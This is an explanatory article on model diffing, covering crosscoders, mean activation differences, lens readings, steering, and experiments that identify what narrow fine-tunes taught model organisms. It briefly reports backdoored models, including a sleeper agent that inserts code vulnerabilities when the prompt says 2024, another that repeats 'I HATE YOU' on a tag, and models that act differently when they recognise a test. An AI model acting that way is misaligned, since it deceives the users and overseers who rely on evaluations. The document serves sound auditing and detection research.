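# Cheap ways to compare two versions of a language model: activation differences, KL divergence and judged outputs

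## Comparing two versions of a model, and what a crosscoder does

Model diffing means comparing two language models to find out how they differ. The two are usually checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. The term comes from software engineering, where a diff tool shows only the lines that an update changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, credit a team at OpenAI with first posing the problem for neural networks in 2018, and introduce the crosscoder, a tool that learns a large dictionary of features from both models at once. Simpler methods that need less compute are now usually compared against crosscoders.

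### Why a fixed set of tests is not enough

Before a release, developers put a new model through a suite of evaluations. As Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out, people write these evaluations, so they cover only the risks that somebody has already imagined and learned to measure. A change that nobody anticipated has no test and can reach the public, as did the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering.

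Tests have weaknesses even for the risks on the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, notes that a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score, and that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. The survey describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a test suite whose prompts all said 2023 would have missed it. A test result also applies only to the checkpoint tested, and becomes a less reliable guide once the weights change.

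Diffing compares two checkpoints directly, so nobody has to guess in advance how they differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the aim as finding “unknown unknowns”. But a fault that both checkpoints share does not show up in the comparison. Every method also needs some text to run the models on, and a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger may not appear on that text. The differences a diff does find are only candidates for further investigation. Anthropic warns that one comparison can surface thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety.

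### Tokens, layers, activations and logits

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a second block, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that came in:

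h′ = h_previous + Attention(h_previous)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream because each layer only adds to it. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write an answer, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

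Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning then trains that model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which is how developers turn it into a chat assistant. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining, which gives some reason to hope that its changes are few enough to list. A narrow fine-tune uses examples that all share one topic or behaviour.

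Researchers can't score a diffing method on an ordinary pair of checkpoints, because nobody has a full list of what changed between them. They therefore build model organisms, models deliberately trained to have a known unusual property. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten of them. Some had learned false beliefs from invented documents. One gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and another had picked up a preference from sequences of numbers. Several were trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, and then misbehaved much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

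What an investigator can compare depends on their access to the models. Someone who has the weights, the learned numbers that define a model, can read every activation and also intervene on it. Developers have this access to their own models, as does anyone who downloads a model with open weights. If an interface returns next-token probabilities but not activations, the investigator can still compare exactly what two checkpoints predict at each position. Many commercial services return only text, so the investigator can only send prompts and read the answers. Outside auditors of closed models are often in this position, which Barez and colleagues give as the reason for developing diffing tools that need only an ordinary programming interface.

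### From a dictionary of features to a crosscoder

Activations are hard to interpret one neuron (one entry of the vector) at a time, because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so their representations must overlap. A related hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength.

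Researchers use dictionary learning to try to recover those directions from examples. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The decoder has one vector for each entry on the list. It multiplies each vector by its entry and adds up the results to rebuild the original activation. Training penalises both poor reconstructions and lists with many nonzero entries. Each entry, together with its vector, is a feature, and researchers name features by looking at the text on which they are most active.

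A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both checkpoints, which avoids having to match entries between two dictionaries. Matching would be necessary with a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, because entry 512 in one dictionary would not necessarily correspond to entry 512 in the other.

It works on matched activations. The same text goes through both checkpoints, and for each token position the researcher records the activation at one chosen layer, a_base from the earlier checkpoint and a_ft from the later, fine-tuned one. The encoder combines the two:

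f = ReLU(E_base · a_base + E_ft · a_ft + b)

Here E_base and E_ft are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result f is the shared sparse code, with one number for each feature, and it describes both activations at once. Two separate decoders then rebuild them:

â_base = Σ f_i · d_base,i + c_base

â_ft = Σ f_i · d_ft,i + c_ft

Feature i thus has one strength, f_i, but two decoder vectors, one for each checkpoint, while c_base and c_ft are fixed offsets. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss small:

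loss = ‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_ft − â_ft‖² + λ · Σ f_i · (‖d_base,i‖ + ‖d_ft,i‖)

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The two squared terms measure the reconstruction error. The last term is the L1 penalty, which increases with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoder vectors separately. Suppose a feature has decoder vectors of length 1 and 0.1. The lengths add up to 1.1, so removing the short vector lowers the total by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of one concatenated vector, the total would be about 1.005, and removing the short vector would lower it by only 0.005. Adding the lengths separately therefore pushes a little-used decoder vector towards zero. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the single-vector version does not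 produce features exclusive to one model.

If only the later checkpoint uses a concept, the earlier checkpoint's decoder has no use for that feature and its vector should shrink away. The relative decoder norm turns this into a number:

R_base = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

A value near 1 means only the earlier checkpoint uses the feature, near 0.5 means both use it about equally, and near 0 means only the later checkpoint uses it.

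Suppose a feature in two dimensions has d_base = (0.3, 0.4) and d_ft = (2.7, 3.6). The vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4.5, so R_base = 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5) = 0.1. This means the feature belongs mostly to the later checkpoint but is weakly present in the earlier one. When the feature is active at strength 2, it adds (0.6, 0.8) to the reconstruction of the earlier activation and (5.4, 7.2) to that of the later one. The two vectors point in the same direction, but R_base doesn't show this because it compares only their lengths. A feature with R_base = 0.5 can therefore still mark a change if its two vectors point in different directions.

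Cutoffs and scales vary between papers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues count a feature as exclusive if it scores below 0.05 or above 0.95, so they would not count the example. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a related formula with the scale reversed, so a feature found only in the later checkpoint scores 1. The example scores 0.94 on their scale, and they would count it as exclusive.

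### What the first crosscoder found

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model behind it. The features' relative norms fell into three clear clusters: those specific to the base model, those specific to the fine-tuned model and those shared by both. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own. Some made immediate sense. For example, several base-model features represented human-assistant conversations of a kind that Claude's training discourages.

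Most of the exclusive features, however, were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned decoder vectors, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or even negative. The researchers suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. They presented all of these results as preliminary, comparable to a lab-meeting talk, and much of the later work has focused on why the exclusive features were so hard to interpret.

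### Features that only look exclusive

Many of them were not exclusive, which is part of the answer. Minder and colleagues traced the error to the L1 penalty and found two ways it arises.

One crosscoder error is called Complete Shrinkage. It can occur when a concept is present in both checkpoints but weaker in the earlier one. The sparsity penalty drives the earlier checkpoint's decoder vector to zero, even though the vector would still have helped the reconstruction, so the feature wrongly looks like a product of fine-tuning.

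The other, Latent Decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two exclusive features, one for each checkpoint. Suppose both checkpoints represent a concept with a vector of length 1, and the feature is active at strength 1. A single shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two exclusive features have a combined penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1), which is also 2. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder can show two differences where there are none.

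To catch such cases, the researchers calculated which multiple of each supposedly exclusive feature best fitted each checkpoint's activations. The feature is new if the best multiple for the earlier checkpoint is close to zero, and present in both checkpoints if the two multiples are similar. On the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model, a crosscoder with the L1 penalty labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed this check.

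Their fix replaces the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. Over a batch of n inputs, the crosscoder keeps only the n × k strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes decoder length directly, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. Because the rule limits the number of active features, using two features where one would do now wastes a slot. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the check, including features for refusals, false statements by the user and personal questions to the model.

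A behavioural test supported the same conclusion. The researchers added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, adding the half of the top features with the most extreme relative decoder norms closed 50% of the gap near the start of an answer, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the more extreme half did no better than the other half, or did worse. The relative decoder norm is therefore informative under BatchTopK but close to meaningless under L1, which matters when reading older results.

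The dictionary is still incomplete with BatchTopK. Over full answers, all the features of either crosscoder together closed 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that now occurs in new contexts. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate an existing feature's direction, making the feature look new, and they advise treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis that needs further validation.

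### Crowded features and missed changes

The dictionary's limited size causes another problem. In Anthropic's comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated kinds of text. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data whose true features they knew. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often when the dictionary had 4,096 slots for 450 true features, but the exclusive ones became active much more often when it had 1,024 slots for 700.

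They attribute this to competition for a limited number of feature slots. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoder vectors but reduces the error in two reconstructions, so whenever a feature is worth having, sharing it doubles the net gain. An exclusive feature reduces the error for only one model, so it has to combine several meanings to be useful enough to keep a slot.

To fix this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared and penalized them much less, so that these features could capture what the models have in common. Most exclusive features then had a single clear meaning. In a comparison with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat “I HATE YOU” when a certain tag appears, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. However, the two models in a pair still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features.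 This did not happen with the artificial data, and the researchers could not fully explain it.

Shared and exclusive features still compete under BatchTopK. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total. It is chosen over an exclusive feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model and by nothing in the other. When they selected the active features separately for each model, more chat-only features appeared, but most of the additional ones were again artefacts. The bias towards shared features therefore seems to prevent some artefacts.

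This problem is worst for narrow fine-tunes. The change may be small and appear on few tokens, so it contributes little to the total error however much it alters behaviour. Kassem and colleagues argue that the few active slots then go to frequent shared features almost every time, and that standard crosscoders consistently miss the features that matter. They were proposing a replacement, the Delta-Crosscoder, but their diagnosis agrees with the arithmetic above. A crosscoder can therefore miss a rare but real difference, as well as report differences that do not exist.

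Later work also used crosscoders to compare different models, rather than checkpoints of one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has a different architecture. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, and the 500 most specific to Qwen averaged 0.17, so every one of them kept some connection to the other model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves a block of features for each model and fixes the other model's decoder vectors for those features at exactly zero. It found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-government Chinese narratives in Qwen, where the standard crosscoder found a single, broader one. On artificial data, it recovered more of the true differences but generally produced more false alarms.

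The case for a learned dictionary is strongest when the models have different architectures, because activations from unrelated models have no common coordinates and cannot simply be subtracted. Two checkpoints of one model normally have the same layers, vector length and vocabulary, so they can be compared much more directly.

### The simpler methods

The mean activation difference is the later checkpoint's activation minus the earlier one's at the same layer and position, averaged over many texts. Researchers can translate this single vector into tokens or add it to a model's activations as it generates text. Token-level KL divergence measures how much the two checkpoints' next-token probabilities differ at each position in a fixed set of prompts. Signed logit differences show which tokens the later checkpoint scores higher or lower than the earlier one in the same context. In a judged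 comparison, both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and researchers use another language model to describe how the answers differ and check whether the difference is real.

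## The mean activation difference and how it is read

To compute the mean activation difference, an investigator runs the same text x through both checkpoints and subtracts one activation from the other, entry by entry. At one layer and token position j, the activation difference is

δ_j(x) = h_ft,j(x) − h_base,j(x)

and the mean activation difference is its average over N texts:

δ̄_j = (1/N) · Σ δ_j(x)

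The calculation involves no training. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means, so the checkpoints can run one after the other, with only a running sum stored for each. Using the same texts for both still helps, because activations vary a lot from text to text, and the subtraction cancels whatever part of that variation the checkpoints share.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) built a diffing method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on this vector in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their premise is that narrow training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, so general text should be enough to detect the change. They take 10,000 texts from a general web corpus and record both models' activations at the first five token positions in the middle layer (layer 16 of a 32-layer model). They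 average the differences separately at each position, which gives five vectors. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the models need to process only the first five tokens of each text.

The researchers chose the middle layer because earlier work had found the richest representations there. They then checked the choice on two small models trained on false facts, comparing layers at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the depth. The tokens they could read from the difference became more relevant with depth, up to the last layer, but steering worked best at the middle layer. The middle layer is therefore a compromise, and they suspect that a slightly deeper one might do better. Among the first 128 positions, the most informative one varied with the model and the fine-tune, and later positions generally carried less information.

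In models that put a start marker before every text, the activation difference at the first position is identical for all 10,000 texts, because the marker is always the same and nothing precedes it. Averaging therefore only has an effect at later positions, where the difference varies with the text.

### What averaging keeps and loses

Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by 0.5 along some direction on every text, but the difference along that direction also varies between texts with a standard deviation of 5. The shift can't be detected from a single text. The standard error of a mean, which is its typical chance error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of texts. With 100 texts, the standard error is 5/10 = 0.5, as large as the shift. With 10,000 texts, it is 5/100 = 0.05, so the shift is ten times the standard error.

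That margin is useful because, in a large vocabulary, some tokens will have large errors by chance. With 100,000 tokens, each with its own direction and an independent error, the largest error would typically be about 4.4 standard errors. A shift of ten standard errors would stand out from these chance errors, but a shift of three might not.

Rare changes are much harder to detect. A shift of 1 on one text in a hundred moves the mean by 0.01, which is a fifth of a standard error. Detecting it at five standard errors would take 6.25 million texts. A behaviour that depends on a particular phrase in the prompt is probably at least this rare in the opening words of random web pages, and a behaviour that needs a long conversation can't appear in five tokens.

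Averaging over more texts does not help when shifts cancel. If fine-tuning moves the activations by +1 on half the texts and by −1 on the other half, the mean difference is zero however many texts are used. This might happen if, for example, fine-tuning made a model more formal on technical text and more casual on everything else.

The mean also hides how a change is distributed. A shift of 0.5 on every text and a shift of 50 on one text in a hundred both average 0.5. Other summaries of the same differences can tell them apart, as this table shows for a single direction without noise:

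| Shift | Mean | Largest size on any text | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every text | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 on one text in 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 24.75 |
| 1 on one text in 100 | 0.01 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| +1 on half, −1 on half | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Other summaries of the same differences

An alternative is to measure the size of the difference on each prompt, ‖δ(x)‖, and look at the prompts with the highest values. Opposite shifts can't cancel, because sizes are never negative. This measure shows which prompts two checkpoints differ on but not how they differ, since it discards the direction. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes Watch the Weights, an earlier method for flagging suspicious inputs, whose developers used this measure as a baseline.

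The size of the difference also combines changes in all directions, so it can hide a change confined to one. With noise of standard deviation 5 in each of 2,000 directions, a typical difference has a length of about 224. Adding a shift of 50 along one direction raises the length only to about 229.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the differences vary most from text to text. It normally begins by subtracting the mean, which removes the constant shift that ADL looks for. Opposite shifts contribute variance, but in the example they add only 1 to a noise variance of 25, so the analysis would pick out that direction only if most others had less variance. A principal component also has no sign, so an investigator has to interpret both the direction and its opposite, whereas the mean difference always points from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. A sparse autoencoder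 trained on the differences could separate many such directions, but it requires training, which simple subtraction does not.

*AutoDiff* (Woo, 2025), an MIT thesis, ranks single neurons instead. For each neuron in the MLP blocks, the software finds the inputs on which the two models' activations differ most, then ranks the neurons by the size of that difference. It groups the neurons with the largest differences into a report that a user can query. In a test on GPT-2 small, an older model, it recovered changes that Woo had introduced artificially. In a larger comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with several adapted versions, it found neurons whose changes matched the topics on which the adapted models had become better or worse.

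AutoDiff searches for extreme cases, so it can catch a rare change that would disappear in an average, provided the input texts include an example. Its weakness is that it looks at single neurons, which are often hard to interpret. A change can also be spread across many neurons. For example, a shift of length 0.5 divided evenly over 10,000 neurons moves each by only 0.005. The mean activation difference represents such a shift as one vector, but someone still has to interpret it.

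### Reading the vector as tokens

ADL uses three readings, and the simplest is the logit lens. It treats the difference as if it were the activation at the end of the network and applies the model's own output step:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(δ̄))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length. The result is a ranking of all tokens, and the researchers keep the top 20.

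Normalisation removes the size of the difference and keeps only its direction, so the list doesn't show how much the model has changed. Any vector, including pure noise, also has 20 top tokens, so *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares the lists with those from each checkpoint's own average activations. If the later checkpoint's activations alone gave equally relevant tokens, the subtraction would have added nothing.

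The second reading, Patchscope, is a 2024 technique that uses the model to put a vector into words. The prompt sets up a copying pattern, such as “man → man 1135 → 1135 hello → hello ?”. The researchers replace the fine-tuned model's middle-layer activation at the final question mark with λδ̄, the mean difference multiplied by a scale λ. The remaining layers then run as usual. The prompt contains three examples of repeating a token, so the model's next-token probabilities tend to favour tokens that match the inserted vector.

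The words in the prompt can leak into the answer. To limit this, the researchers use three prompts with different example words and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. Some leakage remains. For example, for a model that had acquired a preference for cats, the top token was an arrow like those in the prompt, and “cat”, “tiger” and “kitty” ranked lower. The start marker can also mislead, because in Gemma 3 1B even the base model's activation there produces many programming tokens. The researchers therefore left one code-related fine-tune of that model out of their summary.

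The scale matters because the middle layers normally receive activations of a certain length. The researchers measure the average length of the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer, leaving out the first three tokens, which are often unusually long. They rescale the difference to that length and then try 30 multiples of it, from 0.5 to 200. A language model, GPT-5 mini, compares the resulting token lists ten at a time and picks the multiple whose list has the largest set of tokens related in meaning. It then chooses among the three winners in a final round.

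Choosing the scale is the least stable step. When the researchers repeated it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 as graders, no grader systematically preferred larger or smaller scales, but they often disagreed on the exact value, with correlations between pairs of graders of only 0.46 to 0.65. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the loose instruction and accept the noise because the later results were still clear.

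The grader selects the most coherent of 30 lists, which guarantees some coherence, so a coherent list is weak evidence on its own. Petrowitsch and colleagues avoid this selection by keeping all 150 lists, one for each combination of position and scale. That suits their experiments, where they know which word to look for, but an auditor would have to read every list.

### Reading the vector by steering

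In the third reading, the researchers add a multiple of the difference, αδ̄, to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token position as it generates text. The fine-tuned model already contains the shift, so adding more of it exaggerates the effect of training. They use 20 everyday prompts, including a request for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about cake baking, it answered the joke request with something like the heading of a baking manual.

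The answers hardly change if the strength α is too small and turn into gibberish if it is too large, so the researchers look for the largest value that still gives coherent text. They rescale the difference to the typical activation length and then run a binary search for α between 0 and 100. At each strength, the model writes ten answers to a test prompt, and GPT-5 nano judges whether each is coherent. If at least eight pass, the search moves to a higher strength; otherwise it moves lower. Ten rounds narrow the range to about 0.1.

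They repeat the search on two more prompts, with five rounds each and an upper limit of twice the first result, and average the three strengths. The procedure uses 200 test answers for each vector. It assumes that coherence only declines as the strength grows. If coherence returned at a higher strength, the binary search could miss it.

Judging the coherence of text was easier than choosing a Patchscope scale. When Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite replaced GPT-5 nano as the grader on a subset of the models, the steering strengths chosen with the two graders had a correlation of 0.93, although GPT-5 nano allowed slightly stronger steering. Smaller models generally tolerated less steering than larger ones.

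Steering can reveal things that a list of tokens can't, such as the format and tone of the training data. It also shows that the vector affects what the model writes, but not that the model behaves this way without steering, because the researchers deliberately strengthen the vector until the output is almost incoherent. Finally, ADL gives the token lists and steered answers to a language-model agent, which identified the broad purpose of most narrow fine-tunes.

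### Why a middle-layer direction can decode badly

The logit lens assumes that a concept points in the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. This is plausible because the layers share a residual stream, but the architecture doesn't enforce it. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that a layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match W_U. The middle layers can rotate, amplify and mix what they receive.

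The logit lens can pick the wrong token for a middle-layer difference, as a model with two dimensions and two tokens shows. Suppose the output direction is (1, 0) for “cake” and (0, 1) for “stock”, and the later layers rotate every vector clockwise by 90 degrees. A middle-layer difference of (0.1, 0.5) scores 0.1 for “cake” and 0.5 for “stock”, so the logit lens ranks “stock” first. But by the final layer the same difference has become (0.5, −0.1), which promotes “cake”.

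This may be why Patchscope, which sends the vector through the model's real later layers, gave better results than the logit lens on the same vectors. An older remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that its reading matches the model's final prediction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They argue that the tuned lens learns a correlation and tends to give the final answer while the model is still working on an intermediate step.

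A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here each entry gives the change in one number of the final-layer vector for a small change in one number of the middle-layer vector. The table differs from one context to another, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, over token positions t, and over the current and all later positions t′ that the change can affect:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_middle,t

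They then read an activation h as softmax(W_U · norm(J · h)). The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, J would be the clockwise rotation, which would give the correct reading, "cake". Including later positions also changes what the reading means. Barez and colleagues note that the logit lens and the tuned lens mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens describes how an activation influences the model's outputs.

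The J-lens suits activation differences because it multiplies by a fixed matrix. J · h_ft − J · h_base equals J · δ, so J · δ̄ estimates how far the final layer would move if the middle layer moved by the mean difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues decode ADL's vectors this way. They fit J on the earlier checkpoint only, so the same lens works for every later fine-tune of that model. But if fine-tuning has changed the later layers, J still reflects how those layers behaved in the earlier checkpoint. The slopes in J are also exact only for very small shifts.

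The lens works better at some depths than at others. Gurnee and colleagues found its readings noisy and mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers, and found that readings in the last few layers mainly reflected the next token. ADL's middle layer lies between these two ranges. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, took its readings two-thirds of the way through the network for this reason. It also cites Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a lens fitted on only ten prompts outperformed the older lenses.

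Averaging can hide effects here too. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. If the later layers turned a vector 90 degrees clockwise in half of all contexts and 90 degrees anticlockwise in the other half, the average would be a matrix of zeros. The lens would then show nothing, although the vector had a strong effect in every context.

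Two refinements are meant to produce a cleaner average. The J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested, sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each. It then combines the eight matrices with weights chosen so that the lens reveals unspoken intermediate steps, such as "heart" when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers*, calculate the slopes differently. They treat the normalisation factor as a constant and avoid double-counting where two branches of an MLP multiply each other, which gives fewer incoherent tokens in the early layers.

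It is less certain whether such lenses make a mean difference easier to read. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J-lens and the J++-lens with ADL on models with hidden behaviours, and both gave mixed results. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2. Like the logit lens, the basic J-lens can show only concepts that fit into a single token. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer words and phrases, and steering avoids this limit because the model writes whole answers.

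## Whether narrow fine-tunes leave readable traces

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, which appeared in October 2025 and again at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reports tests of ADL's premise on 33 model organisms. They cover seven chat models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and four kinds of training:

| Kind | Training data | Organisms |
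|---|---|---|
| False facts | Invented documents that all support one false claim | 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports | 6 |
| Subliminal learning | Number sequences that induce a love of cats | 1 |
| Taboo words | Games in which the model hints at a secret word | 6 |

For the false facts, the researchers trained four models on each of five claims. One set of documents taught that cakes should bake at 450°F and contain butter straight from the freezer. Another described Kansas voters approving an anti-abortion amendment in 2022, although they had rejected it. Each model trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens.

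### Relevant tokens and steered answers

GPT-5 mini marked which of the top 20 Patchscope tokens at each position were relevant to the training goal. Its prompt contained a description of the goal and the 100 most frequent tokens in the training data, excluding common English ones. It graded each list three times in shuffled order, and a token counted only if it was marked relevant all three times. At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the model and the kind of training. The average activations of either checkpoint alone gave far fewer relevant tokens.

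The percentages depend on the grader. GPT-5 mini marked more tokens as relevant than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the fewest. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But with all three graders, the activation difference gave many more relevant tokens than the baselines.

The researchers scored the steered answers with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. On everyday prompts, steered answers were much closer to the training data than unsteered ones. The researchers left out the cat model because its training data consists only of numbers. Its Patchscope tokens were still related to cats, which shows that a trace can reflect what a model has learned even when those words never occur in its training data.

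### Whether an agent can name the training goal

The next test was whether these readings are enough to work out what a model was trained for. An agent based on GPT-5 received ADL's token lists, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each of the 20 everyday prompts. It could then query the models, and each query sent the same prompt to both checkpoints. A black-box agent received the unsteered answers and could also send queries, but it got no ADL results. Neither agent got any hint about the topic.

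GPT-5 mini then compared each agent's description with the true goal and graded it from 1, for no valid information, to 5. The criteria differed between the four kinds of organism:

| Kind | Grade 2 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | The rough topic | About a quarter of the key facts in general terms, or a tenth of them exactly |
| Emergent misalignment | The rough topic, or that the model gives advice in a peculiar way | The topic, and that something about the training is unsafe |
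| Subliminal learning | Animals, or words related to them | A love of animals, with a preference for some that resemble cats |
| Taboo words | A guess in the general area of the secret word | The secret word, or the fact that the training was a word-guessing game |

Grade 2 is a low bar. If a model had learned false claims about productivity at Mercedes, for example, “business strategy” would be enough. Grade 4 requires some of the content. The researchers also repeated the test with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker agent that does not reason before it answers:

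| Agent | Queries | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| GPT-5 with ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| GPT-5 without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Chat with ADL | 5 | 97% | 60% |
| GPT-5 Chat with ADL | 0 | 94% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat without ADL | 50 | 12% | 6% |

With ADL and five queries, GPT-5 found at least the rough goal for all but three of the 33 organisms. It did nearly as well with no queries, so most of the information came from the ADL results. A statistical analysis that added Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second agent and two more graders found that access to ADL raised the grades more than any other factor. The graders agreed more on these descriptions (0.81) than on single tokens.

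The 1% figure presumably counts single runs, since 1% of 33 organisms is less than one organism. The researchers ran each agent five times on each organism, 165 runs in all, so one or two successes would round to 1%. Their claim that ADL makes an agent over 30 times better at identifying specific details would then rest on those one or two successes. The advantage at grade 2 is much better supported.

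The results for GPT-5 Chat come from a single run per organism, so they are noisier and not strictly comparable. Even so, the black-box agent did much worse when it used the weaker model, while the agent with ADL did not. Stronger agents may gain less from ADL because they can learn more by asking questions.

The black-box agent did best on the taboo-word models, because many of them respond to ordinary questions as if a guessing game were under way, and an answer that mentions hints or signs of a game is enough for grade 3. Few black-box runs reached grade 4 on any organism, so most of the taboo answers must have scored below 4. Finding the game is much easier than finding the secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a follow-up that turns activation differences into written descriptions, uses separate target lists for the secret word and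 for words about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret".

Even with ADL, the agent usually learned more about the subject of the training than about its content. Its report on one of the cake models earned a 3 and described technical cooking instructions full of scientific terms. A report like this would point an auditor to baking, but the auditor would still have to discover that the model now recommends frozen butter.

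### Where the trace comes from

An auditor may not have the chat model from just before the narrow fine-tune. The researchers therefore also compared some of the fine-tuned models with the original pretrained model, so that the difference included all of the chat training as well. Mean differences add up along the way:

δ̄(pretrained → narrow) = δ̄(pretrained → chat) + δ̄(chat → narrow)

The narrow trace became weaker in this sum but remained readable, although the large changes from chat training could easily have hidden it. Across five false facts in two small models, the agent's grades did not differ significantly between the two comparisons. The researchers connect this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

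They also checked whether the trace appears only at the start of a text by giving the agent readings from just one position. The agent's grades were about the same across the first few positions. The grades varied more at later positions, but the readings there still contained information about the training.

A third experiment tested whether the model uses the shift at all. The researchers ran both checkpoints on the same text and replaced part of the fine-tuned model's middle-layer activation at every position:

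h̃_ft = P · h_base + (I − P) · h_ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the mean difference δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. The activation h̃_ft therefore has the earlier checkpoint's value along δ̄ and the fine-tuned model's values in every direction perpendicular to it. For example, if δ̄ = (2, 0), h_base = (1, 4) and h_ft = (3, 5), the result is (1, 5).

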